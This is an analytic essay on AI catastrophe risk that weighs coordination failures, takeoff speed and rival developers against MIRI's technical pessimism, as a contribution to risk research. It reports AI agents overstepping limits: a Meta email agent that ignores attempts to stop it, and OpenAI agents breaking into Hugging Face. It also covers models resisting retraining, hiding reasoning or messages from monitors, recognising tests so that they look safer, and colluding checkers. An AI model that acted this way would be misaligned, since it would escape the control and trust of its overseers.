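Most serious errors would fall short of catastrophe. In 2019, a reversed reward led a language model to produce obscene text, and the failures of July 2026 led to a break-in that people contained. For an error to become an existential catastrophe, the system must be capable of enormous harm, it must cause that harm, and people must be unable to stop it or recover. If 2 percent of releases had a serious error, we should expect three such errors in 150 releases. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.3 percent. That low figure depends on the 1 in 1,000 chance, which is a guess and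 should rise as systems become more capable.

### How much incompetence should people plan for?

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The post argues that well-known stories of AI takeover focus on whether a brilliant AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilization, and that more people should consider whether a moderately capable AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilization that keeps making silly mistakes.

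Its evidence is a list of real mistakes, including the reversed reward. The director of alignment for Meta's superintelligence group connected an AI agent to her own email, and it began deleting messages. It continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. Another Meta agent posted an inaccurate answer without approval, and an employee who followed it caused a serious security incident.

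The neglected scenarios are more useful than the blunders. A government might order a laboratory to turn off its safety measures because they slow deployment. People might openly help a misaligned AI because they find it exciting or profitable. Managers might ignore early warnings, or refuse to use an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2 percent. This last example fits the coordination-centered view almost perfectly, since the technique works and adds little cost. Most of the others require an AI that is already misaligned, so they show how incompetence could worsen a technical failure, not how it could cause disaster alone.

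The post's prediction about ignored warnings has held up well, since OpenAI had internal evidence in May and June and kept going. But the company's record after the attack is less bleak than the post would suggest. It investigated, published much of what it found and stopped some valuable work. The blunders in the post were chosen for being embarrassing, and none did lasting harm. They show that leading companies make silly mistakes, but not how often, or how many other mistakes were caught in time.

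One reader raised the better objection that incompetence may limit itself, because building advanced AI also takes competence. If people and machines are careless enough, the internet may fill with so many scams, viruses and pieces of faulty code that nobody can use it for serious research. Chip factories might stop working long before anyone built a system that could kill everybody. This is reassuring only if carelessness is spread evenly. A company can be excellent at training models and poor at reading its own security alerts, and OpenAI was close to this in June 2026.

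Another reader thought that expectations about competence explain much of the disagreement over how hard alignment is. Optimists point to a method that could work, while pessimists may agree that it could but doubt that anyone will use it properly. Someone who expects low competence has an obvious reason to want AI development paused, but other readers noted that a person can expect low competence without supporting a pause. That person could work on low-effort ways to survive blunders, such as alarms that stop a run by default, though hardly anyone was doing so.

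## Does the view depend on slow progress and many rival developers?

A careless laboratory could cause a disaster in an afternoon, but most other scenarios in the coordination-centered view take months or years. If AI went from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in three weeks, one system, or the company that controls it, might be able to overrule every government before economies had time to stop serving human customers or states had time to stop needing taxpayers. On this argument, people who worry about a Production Web or gradual disempowerment are preparing for scenarios that will never occur.

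The length of time the stories cover supports the objection. Even Critch's fast version of the Production Web lasts more than a year. Kulveit and his co-authors describe changes in what governments depend on, and these changes would probably take several elections.

A fast takeoff would not remove the pressure on developers to skip precautions beforehand, and would probably increase it, because whoever finished first would win more. The precipice model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which only the first team to finish matters, is already close to a fast takeoff with one winner.

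### Four possible worlds

Takeoff may be slow or fast, and power may end up with one actor or several. In this table, "one" means that a single company, state or AI system becomes dominant, even if it had rivals before.

| Claim | Slow, many | Fast, many | Slow, one | Fast, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals rush before takeoff | Yes | Yes, for a bigger prize | Yes, until one pulls far ahead | Yes, for the biggest prize |
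| Careless organizations cause accidents | Yes, but they can learn from small ones | Yes, with little time to recover | Yes, though with less reason to hurry | Yes, and one error may be final |
| Production Web | Yes | Only if takeoff lasts many months | Unlikely, since the dominant actor could stop it | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Mostly no, because any loss of control is sudden | Partly | No |
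| War between AI-equipped states | Yes | Yes, with little time for diplomacy | Mainly before one state dominates | Only if a rival sees the takeoff coming and attacks |

The gradual disempowerment argument partly applies even if AI progress is slow and one state dominates. No competitor would force that state to neglect its people, but it could still stop needing their work and taxes, and so lose its main reason to listen to them.

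A fast takeoff is unlikely to produce many powers. If takeoff lasts three weeks and developers are three months apart, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. Several powers could emerge only if the developers were almost level, or if the leader immediately sold or lost its system to the others.

### Do Critch's processes arise at any speed?

Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that RAAPs can arise whether the companies or machines that carry them out are fast or slow. He thinks their likelihood depends on the structure of the interaction. In a market, for example, the slower firm is at a disadvantage whether a deal takes a month or a second.

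This works when machines make all the decisions. The feedback that sustains such a process comes in rounds, and faster machines get through the rounds faster. The factories in Critch's fast story each build five more a day, so if none of them stopped, the number would multiply by six each day. At one square kilometer per factory, the descendants of a single one would cover all the world's land within 11 days. (This ignores materials, which Critch's factories do run out of.)

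The earlier stages can't speed up as much because people take part in them. In the second half of the first year, one automated organization buys real estate companies and hires about 100,000 carpenters. A takeoff of a few weeks would skip these stages, and what followed would look more like conquest than trade. Critch also accepts that speed changes the odds, since a slow war gives people more chances to make peace. His claim therefore holds only in the weak form that speed doesn't rule these processes out.

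The view depends more on the number of actors than on slow progress. A process can continue regardless of who performs its steps only if others can take over when one actor stops. Critch's stories all involve several powers. He thinks competition makes self-copying factories more likely because it favors whoever produces fastest, though he admits that a single actor could build them too. Rival departments inside a dominant company might produce a similar process, but the company's leaders would have the authority to end it.

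### A catastrophe with no single cause

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tells a story that explicitly depends on both the speed of AI progress and the number of developers. The story takes place between transformative AI, which can do most knowledge work, and superintelligence. Hobbhahn presents it as his median scenario for a catastrophe and says that AI could also turn out very well.

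In the story, AI systems are useful and mostly behave, though they regularly deceive their users or try to turn off their safeguards. They either don't try to seize great power or get caught. Companies keep using them because the benefits outweigh the harm. At least three developers are within six months of one another. Researchers move between them and ideas leak, so competitors adopt each improvement within a few months. The army helps protect the laboratories but hasn't taken them over, and nobody is sure who is in charge.

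Getting from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. Several dangers become serious at almost the same time:

- A state attacks because a rival has gained a decisive advantage in AI or is about to.
- A government or group uses AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a pandemic.
- A company becomes too strong for any government to control and takes power.
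- A country does the same to all other countries.
- A misaligned AI takes control.

One of these eventually causes an irreversible catastrophe. Everyone has acted understandably given the time pressure and what they knew, and everyone blames someone else. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion of 1914.

He also assumes that developers can align transformative AI well enough to profit from it but don't know how to align superintelligence. The story therefore combines coordination failure with an unsolved technical problem, although only the last danger on the list requires an AI that disobeys everyone.

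### Changing Hobbhahn's assumptions

The view depends on how long the leading developer's lead is compared with the takeoff. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts three years, a rival is in the same race for the last 30 months. If takeoff lasts six months, the rival starts its own takeoff only as the leader finishes. Hobbhahn's own ranges include a lead of a year and a half with a takeoff of one year. His story barely works in that case, because it becomes a story about one company or country.

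The gap in ability can also grow while the lead in months stays the same. Suppose a developer is six months ahead, and reaching transformative AI makes its research five times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Hobbhahn's story depends on leaks because they would narrow this gap.

If takeoff lasts only weeks, terrorists would have little time to get hold of the new systems, and governments might not know what was happening. But an AI could still go rogue, a company could still seize power, and a state that guessed what was coming could still attack. If takeoff lasts 15 years, people have time to pass laws and negotiate, and a slow loss of influence becomes a bigger concern than a sudden explosion.

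A longer takeoff also leaves more time for warnings. One reader objected that misaligned AI would probably kill dozens of people well before superintelligence, and that the public would then demand action. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits. The reader noted that countries differ: French voters have tolerated the risk of nuclear accidents, while Germans and Italians have not. The break-in at Hugging Face supports each of them a little. OpenAI halted valuable work in response, though Hobbhahn had thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. But the halts were limited, and nobody had died.

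A single developer could not claim that a competitor had forced it to hurry, and a long lead could give it time for extra safety work. It might not use the time that way, since the companies Hobbhahn describes also have weak security and no clear plan for superintelligence. Two developers are enough for a race, and a third makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because any two that slow down have to worry about the one that doesn't.

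**Alignment.** If developers could align superintelligence too, rogue AI would no longer be a danger, but the other dangers would remain. If they couldn't align even transformative AI, it would give its owner much less of an advantage, and developers would have much less reason to race. That would help only if they realized it in time.

### How large are the leads?

The best public measure of which model leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until February 2024. The top model then changed 17 times, sometimes because a company overtook its own model, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Globaia, a dashboard that uses the same index, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another.

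The leads are also small. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it had 161 points against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, one point is less than a month of progress, and the uncertainty in a single score is several times larger than one point. In Epoch's figures for the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within about four points of each other. That gap is less than four months of progress, and the group includes one more developer than Hobbhahn's condition requires.

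Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For the four-month figure, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if the closed one isn't clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch warns that the gap may be larger than its estimates. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

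Chinese models' lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but ranged from four to 14 months. No Chinese model passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly did so in January 2026, nine months later. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored between two American models that were about five and eight months old.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

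Leads matter less if one developer's AI starts to improve itself much faster than the others' do. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains how recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, could work. A model does part of the research, so the next one arrives sooner and does more of it, which brings the one after that sooner still. Each step leaves less time to check whether the new model is safe.

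METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, provides the strongest evidence, reporting that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. The underlying measurement, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

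Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's many caveats. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to three. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it but called that figure very uncertain. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

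Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. If the difference is real, though, Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. Two companies that started level and improved at 1.9 and 1.4 times the old pace would, after a year, be separated by six months of progress at the old pace.

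Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power keeps growing as before, better methods must supply all the extra speed. If the two used to contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute twice as much, 2.5 times is enough.
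2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that number. Cotra uses a range of two to three, which gives four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Her rough estimate for the present is ten.

The second step is sensitive to how much work is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, the boost is about 6 when the two matter equally, under 4 if work accounts for 70 percent, and about 21 if work accounts for 30 percent. Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But METR considered those answers very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question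 framing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes a less dramatic change. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. People remained central to the work. Hobbhahn's timeline had AI reliably doing eight-hour engineering tasks in 2026, so OpenAI's agents seem to be behind that timeline, although the tasks may not be comparable.

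Public data show less acceleration than Anthropic's internal data. Epoch AI found that the best released score had risen at a constant rate since September 2024. That finding may already be out of date, because Globaia gives the top score as 174, which is 13 points above the June figure and nearly a year's progress at Epoch's rate. Epoch's scores shift by a point or two when it recalculates them, so the jump is probably real but its size is uncertain.

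A developer's lead may also grow without showing in its released models. Anthropic had three internal models stronger than any it had released, and METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding key evidence, citing commercial reasons and the risk that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. If he is right, Anthropic knows something useful that hasn't leaked, and Hobbhahn's assumption about leaks looks weaker.

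Other companies may be speeding up too. The anonymous blog post *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that Google CEO Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more of this over the next year. Executives have an incentive to make such claims to investors, but a general speed-up would keep more companies in the race than one at Anthropic alone.

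### Which world does the evidence favor?

The evidence favors a slow takeoff with many developers, though it is stronger on the number of developers than on speed. The table shows how long a rival would overlap with the leader's takeoff if every developer followed the same path after a fixed delay. The delay is three months for a close American competitor, six for the best open-weight models on Epoch's stricter test, and nine for Chinese models, including the two months ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models.

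| Length of takeoff | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 1 year | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 years | 33 months | 30 months | 27 months |

If takeoff took six months, the race would be among American companies, which the US government could in principle merge or take over. Perhaps only one country would then be in the race, so the companies could still rush, but war between equally equipped states would be less likely. If takeoff took a year or more, China would be in the race too.

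Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the evidence about its speed is indirect. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but the timing depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. At Anthropic's doubled pace, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months. If each further year's worth took half as long as the one before, ten years' worth would take 12 months. If each took 90 percent as long, ten years' worth would take more than three years.

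In the faster case, a rival three months behind would have made two years' worth of progress by the time the leader had made ten. Although the two companies would overlap for nine months, the leader might be able to ignore its rival by the end. A short lead in 2026 is therefore only modest evidence that several powers would still matter after a fast takeoff.

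## Why do technical pessimists think the view misplaces the danger?

Technical pessimists think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so everyone would die even if a careful and united world built one. On this view, competition affects only when the catastrophe happens, so it matters little whether the leading developers are three months apart or nine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, defend this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, but the claim applies to superintelligence built under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques, as the LessWrong post *Book Review* explains. The reviewer agrees but would add a "probably".

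### Why a careful world could fail too

The argument in MIRI's *The Problem* has roughly four steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. A system that can complete long and difficult projects must keep pursuing its aim when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but it never stops trying to win.
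3. Developers can't reliably choose that aim. Training rewards behavior, and many different aims produce the same behavior in training. Evolution rewarded our ancestors only for passing on their genes, and people ended up craving sweet and fatty food, including kinds that harm them.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong aim would want resources that people need to live, and it would be able to take them.

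None of these steps mentions a competitor. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The Go example makes the first step look more certain than it is. Chess programs took about 30 years to get from beating club players to beating the world champion. If AI spent even a few years near human ability, developers could study systems that resembled the dangerous ones and use them as research assistants.

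Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) traces most of the danger to what he calls the first critical try. Engineers usually learn by failing, and developers can fail safely with weak AI systems. But at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone, and they couldn't learn from a failure that did. Whatever made the weak systems behave well must keep working in a system with abilities and options the weak ones never had.

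Some problems may also stay hidden until late. For example, only a fairly capable system could deliberately act aligned to fool its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem is typical, about half of all the problems will appear even later.

Yudkowsky would accept a very powerful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he accepts part of the coordination-centered view's first claim, that alignment is solvable in principle, but he denies that anyone is on course to solve it in time and on the first try.

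People who worry about races often propose replacing them with a single international laboratory. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. The comparison is a little unfair to alignment, since no chemist could ever have succeeded. Doctors facing the plague in 1400 are a closer match, because cooperation would have helped them quarantine ships but wouldn't have given them antibiotics.

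### Who would be in control?

Much of the debate about gradual disempowerment concerns who would end up controlling powerful AI, whether a few hundred owners, a government or nobody. Technical pessimists object that this question assumes somebody could control it. MIRI writes that a country that builds a superintelligence doesn't possess it, because "the ASI has you", and compares the technology to a suicide bomb that kills its owner along with everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, another page of the supplement, that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

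If technical pessimists are right, winning the race is worth nothing, because the winner would die too. Developers would then be racing more because they misjudge the risk than because competition forces them to. Those who believed the pessimists would stop without a treaty, much as a 5 percent risk was enough to make both sides careful in the two-developer game.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could stay in control by setting AI systems to watch one another. He imagines one system designing a machine and another checking the design, where the designer secretly wants to make staples and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could promise the checker half the universe in return for its approval. The two might be able to verify each other's promises by examining each other's code, but people couldn't do this, so they would be left out of the deal.

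This objection applies only to systems far more capable than people. A faulty missile detector or an automated company can do great harm while people can still switch it off, and it matters a lot who has the authority to do so. Critch's Flash War scenario, for example, does not require superintelligence.

### Both camps expect institutions to fail

Technical pessimists are at least as gloomy about institutions as the people they criticize. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". The post was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but someone who holds the coordination-centered view could have made the same complaint about effort.

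MIRI makes similar complaints about companies. OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after several members resigned. Its leader, Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, said the company was cutting corners on safety. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would help, because too few people can tell a good alignment proposal from a fatal one, and everyone with a proposal has a reason to oversell it. MIRI calls this an organizational problem as well as a technical one.

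Yudkowsky and Soares expect an international laboratory to fail in the same way, because its director would have to reject thousands of exciting proposals, probably for decades. They point out that the operators at Chernobyl had tried their safety test three times before the attempt that destroyed the reactor, and that NASA had put off Challenger's launch three times in quick succession. They conclude, half joking, that people can bear only three delays. Two disasters can't establish this, since launches that managers canceled a fourth time get little attention. But Hendrycks and his co-authors warn about the same kind of pressure.

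The two camps also overlap on policy. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant computer chips and requiring advanced AI work to take place at a limited number of monitored sites. It argues that this would be useful even in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems getting stuck in loops with one another and slowing down the internet. Critch and Großmann worry most about this kind of interaction failure.

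Yudkowsky and Soares have published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer as an illustration because they aren't experts in international law. They accept that a ban might require force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they cite the June 2025 US strike on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent and argue that saving the human race would justify limited military action or even war. Someone who fears war between AI-equipped states more than misaligned AI would find this part of the plan much harder to accept.

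### Twenty years without rivals

Because the camps share so much, a thought experiment helps to isolate the disagreement. Suppose a single developer has no rivals and must switch on a superintelligence in twenty years. Its staff are capable and careful, and they start with today's knowledge.

MIRI would expect disaster because it thinks that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky has written that humanity would be in danger even with unlimited time if it had only one try. Someone who holds the coordination-centered view would expect the developer to succeed, since on that view developers fail mainly because they hurry, skip precautions or apply them badly.

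The experiment can also be reversed. Suppose that ten rival developers all receive a cheap and reliable method for aligning any system. Yudkowsky would then expect much less danger, though he thinks that somebody would still have to prevent others from building unaligned systems. Critch would still fear the Production Web. The percentages here are invented to illustrate the two positions and are nobody's forecast:

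| Chance of existential catastrophe | Today's race | One careful developer, twenty years | Ten rivals with a reliable alignment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pessimist | 95% | 75% | 15% |
| Coordination-centered view | 60% | 10% | 45% |

Real estimates often fall between these rows. For example, Greenblatt's estimates imply that strong political will and heavy investment in safety would remove most of the danger of an AI takeover.

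Removing the rivals lowers the pessimist's estimate of the risk by only 20 points, but it raises the estimated chance of survival from 5 to 25 percent. A pessimist should therefore want the race to end almost as much as anyone, even while denying that it is the main problem.

The result also depends on requiring the developer to build. A developer that was free to wait and knew it had no solution could keep waiting. The pessimist has to claim that the developer would wrongly believe it had succeeded, or that its managers would run out of patience. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect both, and the second is an organizational failure.

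### Do current methods already work?

The pessimists' objection would be much weaker if alignment were turning out to be easy. In December 2025 the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. A month later David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

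Garriga-Alonso, who blogs as agarriga, is "fairly convinced", but not fully, of the claim in the title of his post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. The classic worry was that heavy training on imperfect measures would produce systems with alien aims, but he sees models that are kind and somewhat naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old". The idea has gained ground since an older post, *Alignment By Default*, put the chance that AI would turn out aligned if developers simply kept improving it in the usual ways at about 10 percent.

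Garriga-Alonso's evidence is mostly about how models behave. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that sometimes acts upset about shutdown in role-play. When asked seriously, it accepts shutdown if that leads to something better. Garriga-Alonso admits that the model has also resisted retraining, but he expects it wouldn't resist changes toward good ends. He had not tested this and asked Anthropic to check.

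The best quantitative evidence on his side is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from an Anthropic fellowship program. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method to fix it in a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

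The agents tried to raise a score that measures how far a method moves the untrained model toward a perfect result. If a model tells the truth in 40 percent of test cases and a method raises this to 91 percent, the method has closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85 percent of the gap. The score multiplied the results of three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

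The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

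That comparison favors the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The difference in cost is more informative. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960 in fees, excluding the cost of the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. If fixing measurable faults becomes this cheap, competitors have much less reason to skip it, which supports the coordination-centered claim that the technical problem is manageable.

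The study covers only faults that have good tests. Chen and colleagues left out problems that people can't easily grade, such as finding information a model has but doesn't output, because an AI researcher's mistakes on them could go unnoticed. They also found that improving a model's score on just one test did not produce a fix that carried over to other tests. MIRI worries about such cases, where a system meets a measure without serving its purpose.

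Another Anthropic project studied a problem closer to the one that worries the pessimists. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents have outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This setup resembles people supervising a superintelligence. But researchers can grade such an experiment because they already know the right answers, and with a real superintelligence they often wouldn't.

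### What models reveal and what they hide

Stronger models have behaved less reassuringly outside such experiments. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", as Großmann quotes from METR's investigation. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's alignment work is among the best funded in the world and its models still behaved this way, so current methods don't yet work by default in the most capable systems.

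The agent's note also shows that the model wrote its reasoning where a monitor could read it, which is useful. It is uncertain how long this will remain possible. Großmann cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. They found that reading a model's reasoning helps catch misbehavior, but that training the model against the monitor can teach it to hide its intentions. Yudkowsky had predicted this in 2022, writing that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers can avoid this effect by not training against the monitor, but a company in a hurry may be tempted to train against it.

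Großmann lists further weaknesses. Kale and colleagues found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it. Motwani and colleagues showed that agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. Hubinger and colleagues found that deceptive strategies could survive several standard kinds of safety training. After Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how testing works, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Knowing about tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

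The size of this last effect depends on how often a model recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of them, as outside testers reportedly found with Astra, the tests show a rate of 1 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, they show 0.02 percent. A falling rate of misconduct in tests could therefore mean that models are becoming better aligned or better at spotting tests.

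### What present models can't show

MIRI argues that good behavior by current models is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Giving someone power in a board game while they know others are watching wouldn't show whether they can be trusted with great power. Similarly, a system may behave well only because it has no real chance of taking over, and even fairly dim people can work out that they should act nicely until they have an opportunity. Garriga-Alonso asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over when they never have before, and MIRI answers that they have never had the option.

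If this answer means that nothing a weak model does can count as evidence of safety, the pessimists' theory becomes very hard to test before it is too late. Many alignment researchers accept that people must succeed on the first critical try but think earlier experiments can still teach them something, just as a car maker learns a lot about the cars it sells by crashing some of them in tests.

How much the lessons carry over depends on how many separate things must go right. If twenty new problems arise between safe systems and dangerous ones, and developers have a 95 percent chance of having solved each in advance, the chance that they have solved them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. With only three problems, it is about 86 percent. Nobody can count the problems before they appear, but technical pessimists expect many, any of which could be fatal, while optimists expect few and think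 that most failures would leave time for a repair.

Failures in weak models are stronger evidence against optimism than successes are for it, because a method that fails on an easy case will probably fail on a hard one, while success on an easy case proves much less. The events of July 2026 are therefore bad news about current methods, but they don't show that stronger models will aim to take over the world, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test worked.

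### When a solution takes decades

Someone who holds the coordination-centered view can accept nearly all of the pessimists' argument and still reply that a technical problem that takes decades to solve is itself a coordination problem. On MIRI's account, people die if somebody builds a superintelligence before anybody knows how to align one, so the outcome depends on when construction starts as well as on when the solution arrives. MIRI's main remedy, a worldwide ban, targets only construction.

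Yudkowsky's 2022 essay argues that this coordination would be very difficult. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Even if all the strongest developers held back, chips and published methods would keep improving until weaker ones could destroy the world too. So a pact among a few companies would only postpone the danger, and a lasting halt would have to stop progress in chips and AI research everywhere.

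Suppose alignment needs 50 years of research and a worldwide ban has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year. The chance that the ban outlasts the research is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Halving the yearly chance of collapse raises this to about 61 percent, and halving the research time instead raises it to 60 percent. On these numbers, diplomats and alignment researchers could improve the odds by about the same amount, and each would make the other's work more valuable.

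*Success without dignity* suggests that AI systems of roughly human ability may be easy to align, though they may also be fiendishly hard. If they are easy, people could shorten the research by making many aligned ones and using them to prepare for stronger systems. MIRI thinks it is unsound to rely on possibly misaligned AI systems for this work. Even if the plan is sound, it needs time between the first useful helpers and the first superintelligence, and a race uses up that time. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a global treaty, says that some plans for beating China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

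Großmann objects to the halt itself, which MIRI wants to last until researchers have solved alignment. He thinks alignment needs continual adjustment as society changes, so the condition for lifting the halt might never be met. He also warns that waiting for a solution could delay measures against harms that AI is already causing. MIRI could answer that it asks only for a scientific consensus that building superintelligence won't destroy humanity, which is a weaker condition than he assumes. But somebody would still have to judge when that consensus existed, and MIRI doubts that enough people could do so.

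For the next few years, both camps could support many of the same measures, such as tracking chips and preparing to shut AI systems down. They would disagree about whether to let a careful international laboratory build a superintelligence. Someone who blames competition for the danger would have good reason to allow it, while MIRI would refuse.

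## Are AI races and hasty deployment ordinary problems of government?

Technical pessimists think the coordination-centered view underestimates how hard alignment is. Other critics doubt that AI is as unusual as the view assumes. They point out that companies have cut corners under competitive pressure since the steamboat era, and that governments have usually managed to stop them.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, gave the best-known version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to change most of the economy. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they expect the economic change to take decades, and they think people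 can stay in control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

### Why slow adoption would help

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how people and organizations work. A method can improve quickly, but the later steps are slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

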